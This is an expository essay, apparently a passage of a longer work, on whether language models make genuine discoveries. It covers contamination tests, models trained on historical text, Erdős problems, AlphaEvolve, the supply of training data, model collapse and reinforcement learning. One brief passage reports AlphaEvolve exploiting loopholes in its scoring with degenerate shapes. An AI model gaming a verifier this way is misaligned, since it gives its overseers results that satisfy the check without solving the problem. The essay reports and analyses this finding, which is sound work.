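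If it takes five years to master a specialism, it takes 15 to master three and 500 to master 100. Those 100 specialisms form 161,700 groups of three, and most of those combinations will never be found in one person. A team can cover any of them, but only if somebody already suspects that those three specialisms belong together, and the members then have to explain their fields to one another. A language model learns all 100 in one course of training, and every copy of the model has them from the start.

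The closed-book scores give some idea of this range. A good lawyer might beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the legal questions in *AA-Omniscience*, but would correctly answer very few of the questions on software or medicine.

The value of a model's range depends on how deeply it knows each field. In a test reported in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), physicists wrote 67 expert questions about high-temperature superconductors and graded the answers of six AI systems. The two best systems worked from a library of 1,726 sources, built from review articles that experts had chosen. Systems that relied on the open web tended to mix established theories with speculative ones, and often failed to notice that later work had disproved a hypothesis. The systems dated from late 2024, and all six could consult documents, so the test doesn't measure what a current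 model has in its weights. But the results suggest that factual quizzes miss one part of expertise, which is knowing which papers to distrust. Specialists often learn this from colleagues, because not every weak result gets a published refutation.

Step 3 of the argument therefore needs correcting. Although a model knows about many fields, it probably starts behind the best specialists in each one, and it is furthest behind where their skill is manual.

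A model also has to recall the right fact when it is needed, and the work of Calderon and colleagues suggests why models have been slow to make connections like Don Swanson's. They found that models recall a fact best in a setting like the one where they learned it, and that most still have trouble recalling it in the reverse direction, a problem known as the reversal curse. Papers on fish oil start from the oil, but someone working on Raynaud's disease starts from thick blood and has to work backwards to the oil. GPT-5 recalled 9 percentage points fewer facts in the reverse direction when it answered immediately, but only about 2 points fewer when it could reason first. Models that reason before they answer may therefore be able to use more of their broad knowledge than the models of 2023 could.

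## Tests of whether models add to what they were taught

It is hard to tell whether most apparent discoveries by language models are new, because the result may already be somewhere in the trillions of tokens of training text, perhaps in another language or notation. A model that reasons from thick blood to fish oil, for example, repeats a connection that Don Swanson published in 1986, and it has probably read about his work. Companies rarely publish their training text, and a search for exact phrases would miss a theorem stated in other terms.

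Some researchers control what a model could have read, either by training it only on old text or by inventing a subject that no text describes. Such a test can show that a model can work things out for itself, but it doesn't add to human knowledge, because the researchers already have the answer. Other researchers give models problems that nobody has solved. A solution does add to human knowledge if the problem really was unsolved, which is harder to establish than it sounds.

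### Recognizing an answer

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment that shows how much memory can make a model look more capable than it is. The researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters five episodes, each with two competing explanations, and asked it to pick out the reinterpretation, roughly the explanation that gave the known facts a new meaning. In one episode, distant exploding stars looked dimmer than expected, either because the expansion of the universe was speeding up or because grey dust was blocking the light. Another set Einstein's relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, an invisible medium thought to carry light. A third concerned quasicrystals, and the researchers made up the last two.

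The model was right in 87 percent of 60 trials when it saw the real names, and in 48 percent when the researchers renamed every quantity and theory. Guessing would be right half the time. With the names changed, the model's score on quasicrystals fell from 100 to 50 percent. Its score on relativity stayed at 100 percent, but only because the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called.

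Memory may not explain the whole drop. The score also fell, from 83 to 25 percent, on the two made-up episodes, which the model can't have read about. Readers use names to understand what a quantity is, so removing them makes reasoning harder as well as recall. With five episodes and one fairly small model, we can't say how much of the drop comes from each.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026), an overview of models trained on historical text, warns that when a modern model is told to forget what it knows, later knowledge can still affect its answers, especially if that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. A model told to write as a physicist of 1904 might never mention Einstein but could still pick out the puzzles of that year that turned out to matter.

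A cleaner method is to test models on results that appeared after their training data ended. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses this method in materials science and in regulatory genomics, the study of the DNA that switches genes on and off. A model gets credit only if it reproduces the later result exactly. The researchers also trained models on datasets with a controlled share of "monofacts", facts that appear only once. In two families of models, a higher share of monofacts led to more discoveries.

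The reasoning comes from a method for estimating unseen species. If a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 5 percent. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a dataset, many more probably lie outside it, and a model trained on it will make more statements that the data doesn't contain. Kalai and Vempala used this argument in 2024 to explain hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently. If both results hold up, discovery and hallucination have a common source, and a model that produces more new truths will also tend to produce more new errors, which someone then has to separate from the truths.

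### Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind. According to The Asia Business Daily, he suggested training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would accept success as proof of AGI, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have.

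Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was already in print by 1911. Special relativity was six years old. Since 1907 Einstein had been arguing that a person falling freely feels no gravity, so gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. The model would still have to recognize that these things were connected and then find equations that fit, which took Einstein years of false starts. A pass would be extraordinary, but we would learn little from a failure, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, including many who extended physics in smaller ways.

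Nobody has yet run the test with a model comparable to today's best ones. The most substantial attempt at a model trained only on old text is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Its cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test, since general relativity was already 15 years old. Suitable targets would be Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, or the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier. Levine and colleagues suggest these but don't report trying any.

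Talkie was tested on writing programs in Python, a language created about 60 years after its cutoff. It was given a few example functions and 100 attempts at each new problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. Models trained on old text did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly as they got larger. Their correct solutions were all either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus sign.

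That is a modest achievement, but it is hard to explain as recall, since almost none of talkie's training text could have contained Python. It suggests that the model had learned something general about reversing a procedure and could apply it in an unfamiliar notation, though not that it could have invented the notation.

Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* were to talkie. A text is more surprising if the model gave a lower probability to its words. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This pattern may not measure how far ahead the model can predict, because later years can apparently be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to what is in a model's training data. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with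 a cutoff in 1840, reports that the years after 1840 were also more surprising to a model whose training data included the history book used in the test.

Michael Hla's model from the Machina Mirabilis project comes closer to the Einstein test. It has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1900, which contained neither quantum theory nor special relativity. Hla described to it the results of experiments that later led physicists to both theories. In some answers, the model suggested that light consists of definite quantities of energy and that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly and saw these answers only as glimpses of intuition.

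His caution seems right. Physicists in 1900 had thousands of experimental results to consider, and much of their work was finding the few that undermined existing theory. Hla did that part for the model in his prompts. The model's answers also contain only words, with no formula. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light carries energy in separate quantities, each equal to a fixed constant times the light's frequency. This implied that the energy of the fastest electrons knocked out of a metal would increase linearly with the frequency, which Robert Millikan tested about a decade later. The phrase "definite quantities" alone would have given him nothing to measure. A model that produces many vague answers will sometimes produce one that resembles the truth to a reader who already knows it.

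### Why the old models settle so little

Both models are small and were trained on very little text by current standards. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on nearly 60 times as many tokens as talkie. Much of talkie's text also contains errors because software transcribed it from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions gets only 30 percent of the performance that human transcriptions would give for the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70 percent. More accurate modern software tends to insert modern facts into the old pages, so it isn't an easy fix.

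To measure the effect of training talkie on old text, the researchers built a "modern twin" with the same design and trained it on web pages with the same amount of computation. The two performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Talkie did worse on knowledge questions, though about half of the gap disappeared once the researchers removed questions that made no sense in 1930. A twin is also the right control for tests of discovery. If talkie fails to invent something and its twin can't follow the same reasoning even after training on modern text, the failure is probably due to the models' size and isn't evidence about whether models can go beyond their data.

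Talkie's size certainly limits its performance. *Chronologic* (2026), an outside benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that the version of talkie trained to follow instructions struggled with complicated fill-in-the-blank questions. It was better at writing passages that could have come from a given period, and beat GPT-4o as well as other models with published weights on that task.

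The other problem is that later text gets into the training data. A library may give a modern reprint its original date, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or a footnote. Levine and colleagues built software to filter out anachronisms, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie could still identify which laws Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The chat version was also exposed to modern influence because its makers used Claude models to rate its answers and to hold practice conversations with it.

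Such leaks hardly affect the Python result, because a stray footnote about the United Nations wouldn't teach a model to program, but they could ruin a test on relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking a model about 2,344 historical events, on the principle that correct answers about events after the cutoff must come from later text. But a model could pass that check perfectly and still have read a modern footnote explaining what was wrong with the aether.

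Larger models would make failures more informative. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, in the summer of 2026. They also estimated they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The planned model seems not to have appeared on schedule, since *Time Machine Experiments*, dated September, still lists the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest of its kind.

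In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack any mechanism for abduction, one of three kinds of inference he distinguishes, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He doubts that the problem is the models' size. Deduction applies a rule to a case, such as predicting that a rail will expand on a hot day because metal expands in heat. Induction infers that rule from many rails. Abduction proposes an explanation for something puzzling, such as a buckled track. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that Einstein had too little data to reach those assumptions by induction, and couldn't have deduced them because they were his starting point. Zahavy concludes that Einstein reached them by abduction. He thinks language models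 might acquire a mechanism for it from models that simulate the physical world.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) similarly argues that some discoveries require changing the range of possible explanations, which people do only when a theory's existing rules become too hard to maintain.

Zahavy has identified a real difference between general relativity and the later results that models reproduce in materials science. His claim that models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is much stronger, and he supports it with a historical case rather than an experiment on models. Very few human discoveries resemble general relativity, so a model limited to the other two kinds of inference might still add a great deal to engineering.

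### Physics that no textbook contains

Researchers can also test a model by asking it about a world where its knowledge is wrong, rather than by taking that knowledge away. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave three leading models of the time everyday descriptions of how things behave in such a world and asked them to work out the rules.

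In the first world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so F = mv replaces Newton's F = ma. A block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because of what it is. In the third, which Zhang calls Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 percent a second, without friction or any other cause. These quantities include the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup, the rate of a spinning top and the radius of an orbit.

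The models saw 10 to 12 observations but were never shown the rule. They had to propose a set of rules, rewrite them precisely enough for someone else to use, and predict what would happen in new situations. Each stage took place in a new conversation that contained only the earlier answers. A list of forbidden words such as "inertia" and "energy" discouraged the models from copying textbook physics. Two language models graded the answers, and a person settled their disagreements. A model passed a trial only if it passed every stage. In the first two worlds, the set of rules also had to be economical and well organized.

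| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force produces speed (F = mv) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

These totals understate what the models worked out. In the first world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials and failed three of them only because its rules were repetitive or badly organized. If we ignore organization, 9 of the 15 trials pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a more serious error, slipping back toward F = ma in four of its five trials although the observations contradicted that law.

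Strict grading may help explain the zero for Decay World. In 7 of 15 trials the models found the general rule, including that the same rate applied to pendulums, cups, tops and orbits. Each trial also required four numerical predictions and one other. None of the 60 numerical predictions had the quantity changing in the wrong direction, and 37 had the right size. A model that gets each number right 62 percent of the time will get all four right only about 15 percent of the time, so few trials would pass even if nothing else went wrong.

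The 23 wrong numbers are more informative than the zero. The most common error was to assume that the energy decayed, rather than the swing itself. Suppose a weight on a spring swings 10 cm to either side. If the swing shrinks by 1 percent a second, after 100 seconds it is 10 × 0.99^100, or about 3.7 cm, which matches one of the observations. In ordinary physics, the energy of a swing is proportional to the square of its width, so if the energy falls by 1 percent a second, the width falls by only about half a percent, giving about 6 cm. A model that made this error had stated the new rule correctly but calculated with what it had learned in training.

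Some of the failures in Aristotle's world seem unfair. Claude predicted that a feather in an airless chamber would fall straight down, and this counted as an error because Aristotle held that a vacuum was impossible. It isn't obvious how anyone could have learned that vacuums were impossible from a dozen remarks about carts, stones and smoke. Models also broke the rules if they used a forbidden word, even to say that it did not apply.

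The test has other limits, several of which Zhang acknowledges. Five trials per model are too few to rank the models, and stronger models have since come out. The first world is also not completely foreign to the training text, because something close to F = mv holds for an object dragged through honey, and physics teachers often write about students who think it applies to all motion. Still, the test gives reasonably good evidence that these models could infer a rule that contradicts most of what they had read, though not reliably.

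### Open problems in mathematics

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that this badly misrepresented what had happened. He listed a problem as open when he did not know of a solution himself, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted the announcement.

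GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that the list's maintainer had missed, which is what Farrell and colleagues would expect of a cultural technology. The episode also shows how easily inherited knowledge can be mistaken for new knowledge in a field where specialists keep careful records. The mistake came to light within days because one person knew the list well enough to object.

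AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, produced results that are easier to interpret. It uses language models to write and revise computer programs, runs each one, scores the output, and builds on the best programs. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and found a better one in about 20 percent.

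AlphaEvolve's matches with the best known solutions are weak evidence of discovery, since those solutions were probably in the training text. Its improvements are stronger evidence, because a model can't recall a solution that nobody had found. Anyone can also check them without trusting DeepMind, for example by measuring how densely a new arrangement packs its shapes.

It can still be hard to tell how much was already known. AlphaEvolve's most widely reported result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The obvious method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. But Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48. Winograd's method works only if a × b always equals b × a. That is true of complex numbers but not of tables, so one can't use it to multiply larger tables by cutting each into 16 smaller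 ones and treating those as single entries. AlphaEvolve's method does allow this, which is why it counts as new. Someone who knew about only one of the earlier methods would have misjudged the size of the advance.

A later result at OpenAI concerned a much more famous question. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A simple square grid of 10,000 points has 19,800 such pairs, just under two for each point. Erdős knew that some other grids have somewhat more, and he conjectured that no arrangement has very many more. Zhang notes that in May 2026 OpenAI reported a counterexample from an internal model, which nine outside mathematicians helped verify. The conjecture had stood for 80 years, so the model is unlikely to have recalled the answer. This is probably the clearest case here of a language model extending what people knew, though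 Zhang points out that people had supplied the precise question and the standard for a correct answer.

Single successes don't show how often models fail. In September 2026 the research organization Epoch AI reported on 68 Erdős problems that were still open. Models solved two (3 percent) within a fixed budget. Including attempts outside that budget, the total was five reported solutions (7 percent). The first figure is the better guide to what someone can expect from a model, because the second can rise with each extra attempt. Neither shows how models compare with mathematicians, since generations of experts have failed to solve some of Erdős's problems, while others have had little attention. After the events of 2025, each solution also has to be checked against the literature before it counts as adding to what the model was taught.

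OpenAI made many more such claims on 6 October 2026, when it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not released. Its claim the month before about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from the same model. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that the manuscripts include a result on where the Riemann zeta function can't be zero and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. Either would greatly interest specialists.

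Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt that the conclusion follows, but it doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches the manuscript's English or that the result is new. People have to check both. By 7 October they had had one day to do so, so it was not yet known how many of the manuscripts contained discoveries.

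### When there is no proof to check

Claims outside mathematics have been harder to settle. On 23 September 2026 Reuters published *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. *The New York Times* then ran an article headlined *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A research group in Copenhagen told the newspaper that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

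If the group is right, the important information may have reached the model through a conversation rather than its training text. Training only on old documents wouldn't rule this out, and neither would searching the published literature, because some of the Copenhagen work was known only to the people doing it. To find out what Claude contributed, someone would have to check the records of what each side told the model and when. The dispute is over who found the enzymes, so the description of them may be accurate whichever side is right.

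Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by taking questions from two unpublished AI research projects meant for NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, so the model couldn't have read the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 (programs in which the model plans and carries out long tasks by itself) did all the engineering for both studies. The original researchers then judged the results and rejected both. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

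Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. But the failures are informative because the agents managed the work that a computer can check and fell short on the work that takes an expert's judgment, which Byrnes would call discernment. AI research has good automatic tests for whether a program runs and how well it scores, but none for whether an experiment answers the question that prompted it or whether the conclusion is worth having.

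### The price of checking

The strongest results so far come from problems where checking is cheap, probably because a model's owners can then afford to test many wrong ideas. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's ideas is correct. If a computer can check each idea for ten cents, finding a correct one costs $100 on average. If each idea needs a $5,000 laboratory experiment, finding a correct one costs $5 million on average and may take years, even though the model is equally good.

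Better discernment would narrow the gap. Zhang tested something close to it by having the models review their own work at the end of each trial. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained an error in the physics, and in 22 of them the model reported none. Model graders were not dependable either, and nobody could have known beforehand which one to believe. When the two graders disagreed, the person who settled the disagreement sided with the Claude grader in 3 of 17 cases about Aristotle's physics and in 10 of 12 cases in the F = mv world.

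Even a verifier that is quick and easy to run checks only what its makers thought to include. When the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve on another large set of problems in 2025, they found it very good at exploiting loopholes in the scoring, for example by producing degenerate shapes that technically satisfied the rules. They had to tighten the scoring and run the problem again. A mathematician can do that in an afternoon, but a biologist who discovers that an assay was measuring the wrong thing may lose a season's work.

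Mathematics also has the advantage that its unsolved problems are stated exactly, so everyone agrees in advance on what would count as a solution. In most research, deciding on the question is part of the job, and no verifier exists until someone has done that. Once people have turned part of a field into a precise problem with a score, as they have with protein folding, programs can make rapid progress on that part. The rest of the field still depends on experiments and people's judgment of them.

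Only some properties of an engineering design can be checked quickly. Software can work out in minutes whether a proposed bridge will carry its load, so a model could try thousands of shapes and keep the lightest one that does. But there is no quick test for how the bridge's joints will hold up after thirty winters of road salt.

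## How a model can learn once the human text is used up

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and developers may use up the useful part of it within a few years. After that, models would have to learn from their own attempts, from other models or from contact with the world. Only some of these sources can take a model beyond what people have written, although the others appear to do so.

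### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would use up all the high-quality text by 2024. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues moved the date to about 2028 after learning that carefully filtered web pages can be as good for training as books and scientific papers, and that training a model on the same text several times can improve it.

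One estimate of how much human text is available for training starts from the size of Google's index, estimated at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives some 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a middle estimate of 510 trillion. Much of this text is too poor to train on, so only 10 to 40 percent of it is counted, and the figure is then raised to allow for training on the same text more than once. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion and counting it three times gives 306 trillion. The final estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

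The largest training sets of 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach about 332 trillion tokens in 2028, slightly more than the estimated supply of human text. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of computing power and estimated an 80 percent chance that developers will use up the supply between 2026 and 2032. It could happen sooner if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run.

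New writing will not keep up with the demand for training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts the growth of web text at 3 percent a year, while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year. The best amount of text for a training run rises roughly with the square root of the computing power, so fourfold growth requires about twice as much text every year.

By this measure, the text had not run out at the end of 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two newest models on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is about a ninth of the estimated supply and well below the 58 trillion that the trend implied. Other leading companies mostly keep their figures secret and may have used more. Still, Elon Musk's claim that AI had already exhausted all human data seems to have been wrong, and OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t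 run out of data* also disputes it.

High-quality text can run out much earlier than text as a whole. The 300 trillion tokens include the value of training on the same text repeatedly, so there may be only about 100 trillion distinct tokens, most of them from ordinary web pages. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, and that each later pass adds less than the one before. This may be why an expert panel convened by Stanford University concluded in November 2026 that developers are running short of new, high-quality data (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

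Other stocks of human text are hard to use. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold something like a quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues think adding them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and training on people's private messages would seriously violate their privacy. Paying people to write more would hardly help either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

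Models write far more cheaply than people do. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. If a model could learn from such text, the supply of text would hardly limit training.

### What a model can learn from its own output

A model learns nothing from an unfiltered sample of its own writing. Pretraining scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model answers a certain question "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent. A large sample of its answers will contain the same proportions. If the model keeps predicting "yes" at 70 percent, its average score on the sample is 0.881 bits. The score rises to 0.922 if it moves to 80 percent, and to 0.912 if it moves to 60 percent. The model's existing prediction already gives the lowest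 average score on text it wrote itself, whether the right answer is yes or no.

Training the model on answers sampled at a lower temperature does change it, but it becomes more certain without gaining any information about the question. At a temperature of 0.5, 84 percent of the same model's answers are yes. If developers train it on those answers and repeat the process, the figure rises to 97 percent and then to 99.9 percent.

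A model can learn from its own output if a verifier checks it. Suppose a model writes programs for a task and one in 1,024 passes the tests. Developers discard the rest and train the model until it writes only the passing programs, in the same proportions as before. Each of those programs is now 1,024 times as likely as it was. That is a shift of log2(1,024) = 10 bits, the most information that the answers to ten yes-or-no questions can provide. If every program passes, the tests remove nothing and the shift is log2(1) = 0 bits. The model also learns nothing if no program passes, because the developers then have nothing to train it on.

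Those ten bits come from running the programs, and nobody had to write them down first. But finding one success takes 1,024 attempts on average, so each attempt yields only about a hundredth of a bit. When half of the attempts pass, a success provides only one bit but takes two attempts on average, so each attempt yields half a bit. A model therefore learns about fifty times as much per attempt from problems it solves half the time as from problems it solves once in 1,024 tries.

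The knowledge a model inherits from pretraining brings many problems within reach of trial and error, which the four-step argument leaves out. This would be true even if pretraining gave the model no lead over human designers. A random generator choosing from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular 20-token program once in 10^100 attempts, so it would learn nothing from a verifier in the lifetime of the universe. A model trained on a lot of code may get the same program right one time in ten.

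How useful the bits are depends on the problem. Someone who tries all the settings of a lock with 1,024 combinations gains ten bits about that lock and none about the next one. Programs and proofs have more in common with one another than lock combinations do, so success on one can help with others, but how much it helps has to be measured by experiment.

### Model collapse

The best-known warning about training on generated text came from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text got steadily worse, which the researchers called model collapse. One passage began with medieval church architecture and by the ninth generation had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

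*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes model collapse mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data. Rare facts disappear first, and common ones take up the space they leave. If a fact appears in one line out of 1,000 and the next model trains on 1,000 generated lines, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains it. If none does, later models cannot recover it.

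Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that these experiments threw away the old data at every step, which developers have no reason to do. When they kept the original text and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. They also showed mathematically that, in a simple statistical model, every generation adds the same amount of error if new data replaces old, so the total after ten generations is ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, the tenth generation adds only a hundredth of the first generation's error (1/10²), and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first.

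Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping a tenth of the original data reduced the damage a good deal. Later researchers showed that regularly adding new human text also prevents collapse, and some have calculated the best mixture of human and model-generated text. Developers can keep using the existing human text, so model collapse is probably manageable for them. It is a worse problem for a future archive or search index where nobody can tell which pages people wrote.

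A model trained on the original text plus its own unfiltered output avoids getting much worse, but it has no new source of information to make it better. Gerstgrasser and colleagues always drew their generated text directly from the previous model and left filtering for future work, so their experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a verifier picks out the good attempts.

### Learning Go without human games

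DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero showed in 2017 how far selection can go without human examples. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first studied games between strong human players, while AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and random play. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it was playing better than the earlier version within 36 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to none. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had defeated the best human professionals.

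Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by its neural network's guesses about good moves and likely winners. This search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. The training program then adjusted the network to make that move its first guess and to better predict the game's winner. These adjustments improved the guesses that guided later searches.

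During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them in favor of others. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within a day. Human games would have helped at first and then held the program back, at least with that method of training.

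The program depended on a perfect simulator. The rules of Go determine exactly what position follows each move and who has won, so a computer can try a move, see what it leads to and take it back. At 200 moves a game, the 4.9 million games involved roughly 1.6 trillion simulations, all of them correct. Go also allowed the program to play against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong. However much it improved, it still won half its games, and it never faced a task so hard that it had no signal to learn from.

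Engineers have simulators too, but theirs are approximations. A model that searched 1.6 trillion simulated bridges would probably find one that succeeded only because of an error in the simulation, much as AlphaEvolve found loopholes in its scoring. Most fields have no simulator at all, and few provide an opponent whose strength adjusts to the model's. AlphaGo Zero shows that a designer can outdo the whole human record without inheriting any of it, but it did so in a game where a computer can check everything.

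### New abilities or old ones made reliable

Developers now train language models in a somewhat similar way, through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce attempts that a verifier accepts. This greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the model new abilities or only makes it better at using the ones it got from human text.

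*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1 percent, that chance is 1 percent with one attempt and 92 percent with 256. A high k therefore shows what a model can do occasionally, which an ordinary test score mostly misses.

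In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves one 20 percent of the time and the other 2 percent of the time before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solves the easier one 90 percent of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Average share of problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11% | 62% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

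Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on problems in mathematics, programming and image interpretation. They repeatedly found that the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems that the model solved on its first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

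The original models were also already fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions, though this part of the study used only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers practiced it in early 2025, makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce but causes it to lose some of the rarer ones. This narrowing resembles model collapse, except that a verifier determines which solutions remain.

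Yue and colleagues checked whether the original models were reaching right answers by guessing. On the AIME, one of the competitions they used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have about a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. They read the reasoning by hand on some of the hardest problems. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in an easier set of school problems, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

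Later in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues addressed the objection with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if its answer and reasoning are both correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even at 1,024 attempts. But they used another language model to judge the reasoning, and such judges make mistakes.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia thought earlier training runs had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original failed at no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. In mathematics, where it was already good, training sometimes produced little gain or even a narrowing like the one Yue and colleagues had seen.

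*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, also from 2025, suggests how this could happen. They taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, giving each operation a meaningless name that the model can't have seen before. They then rewarded it for correctly applying two operations in a row. The model also got better at longer sequences of operations, which it had never practiced.

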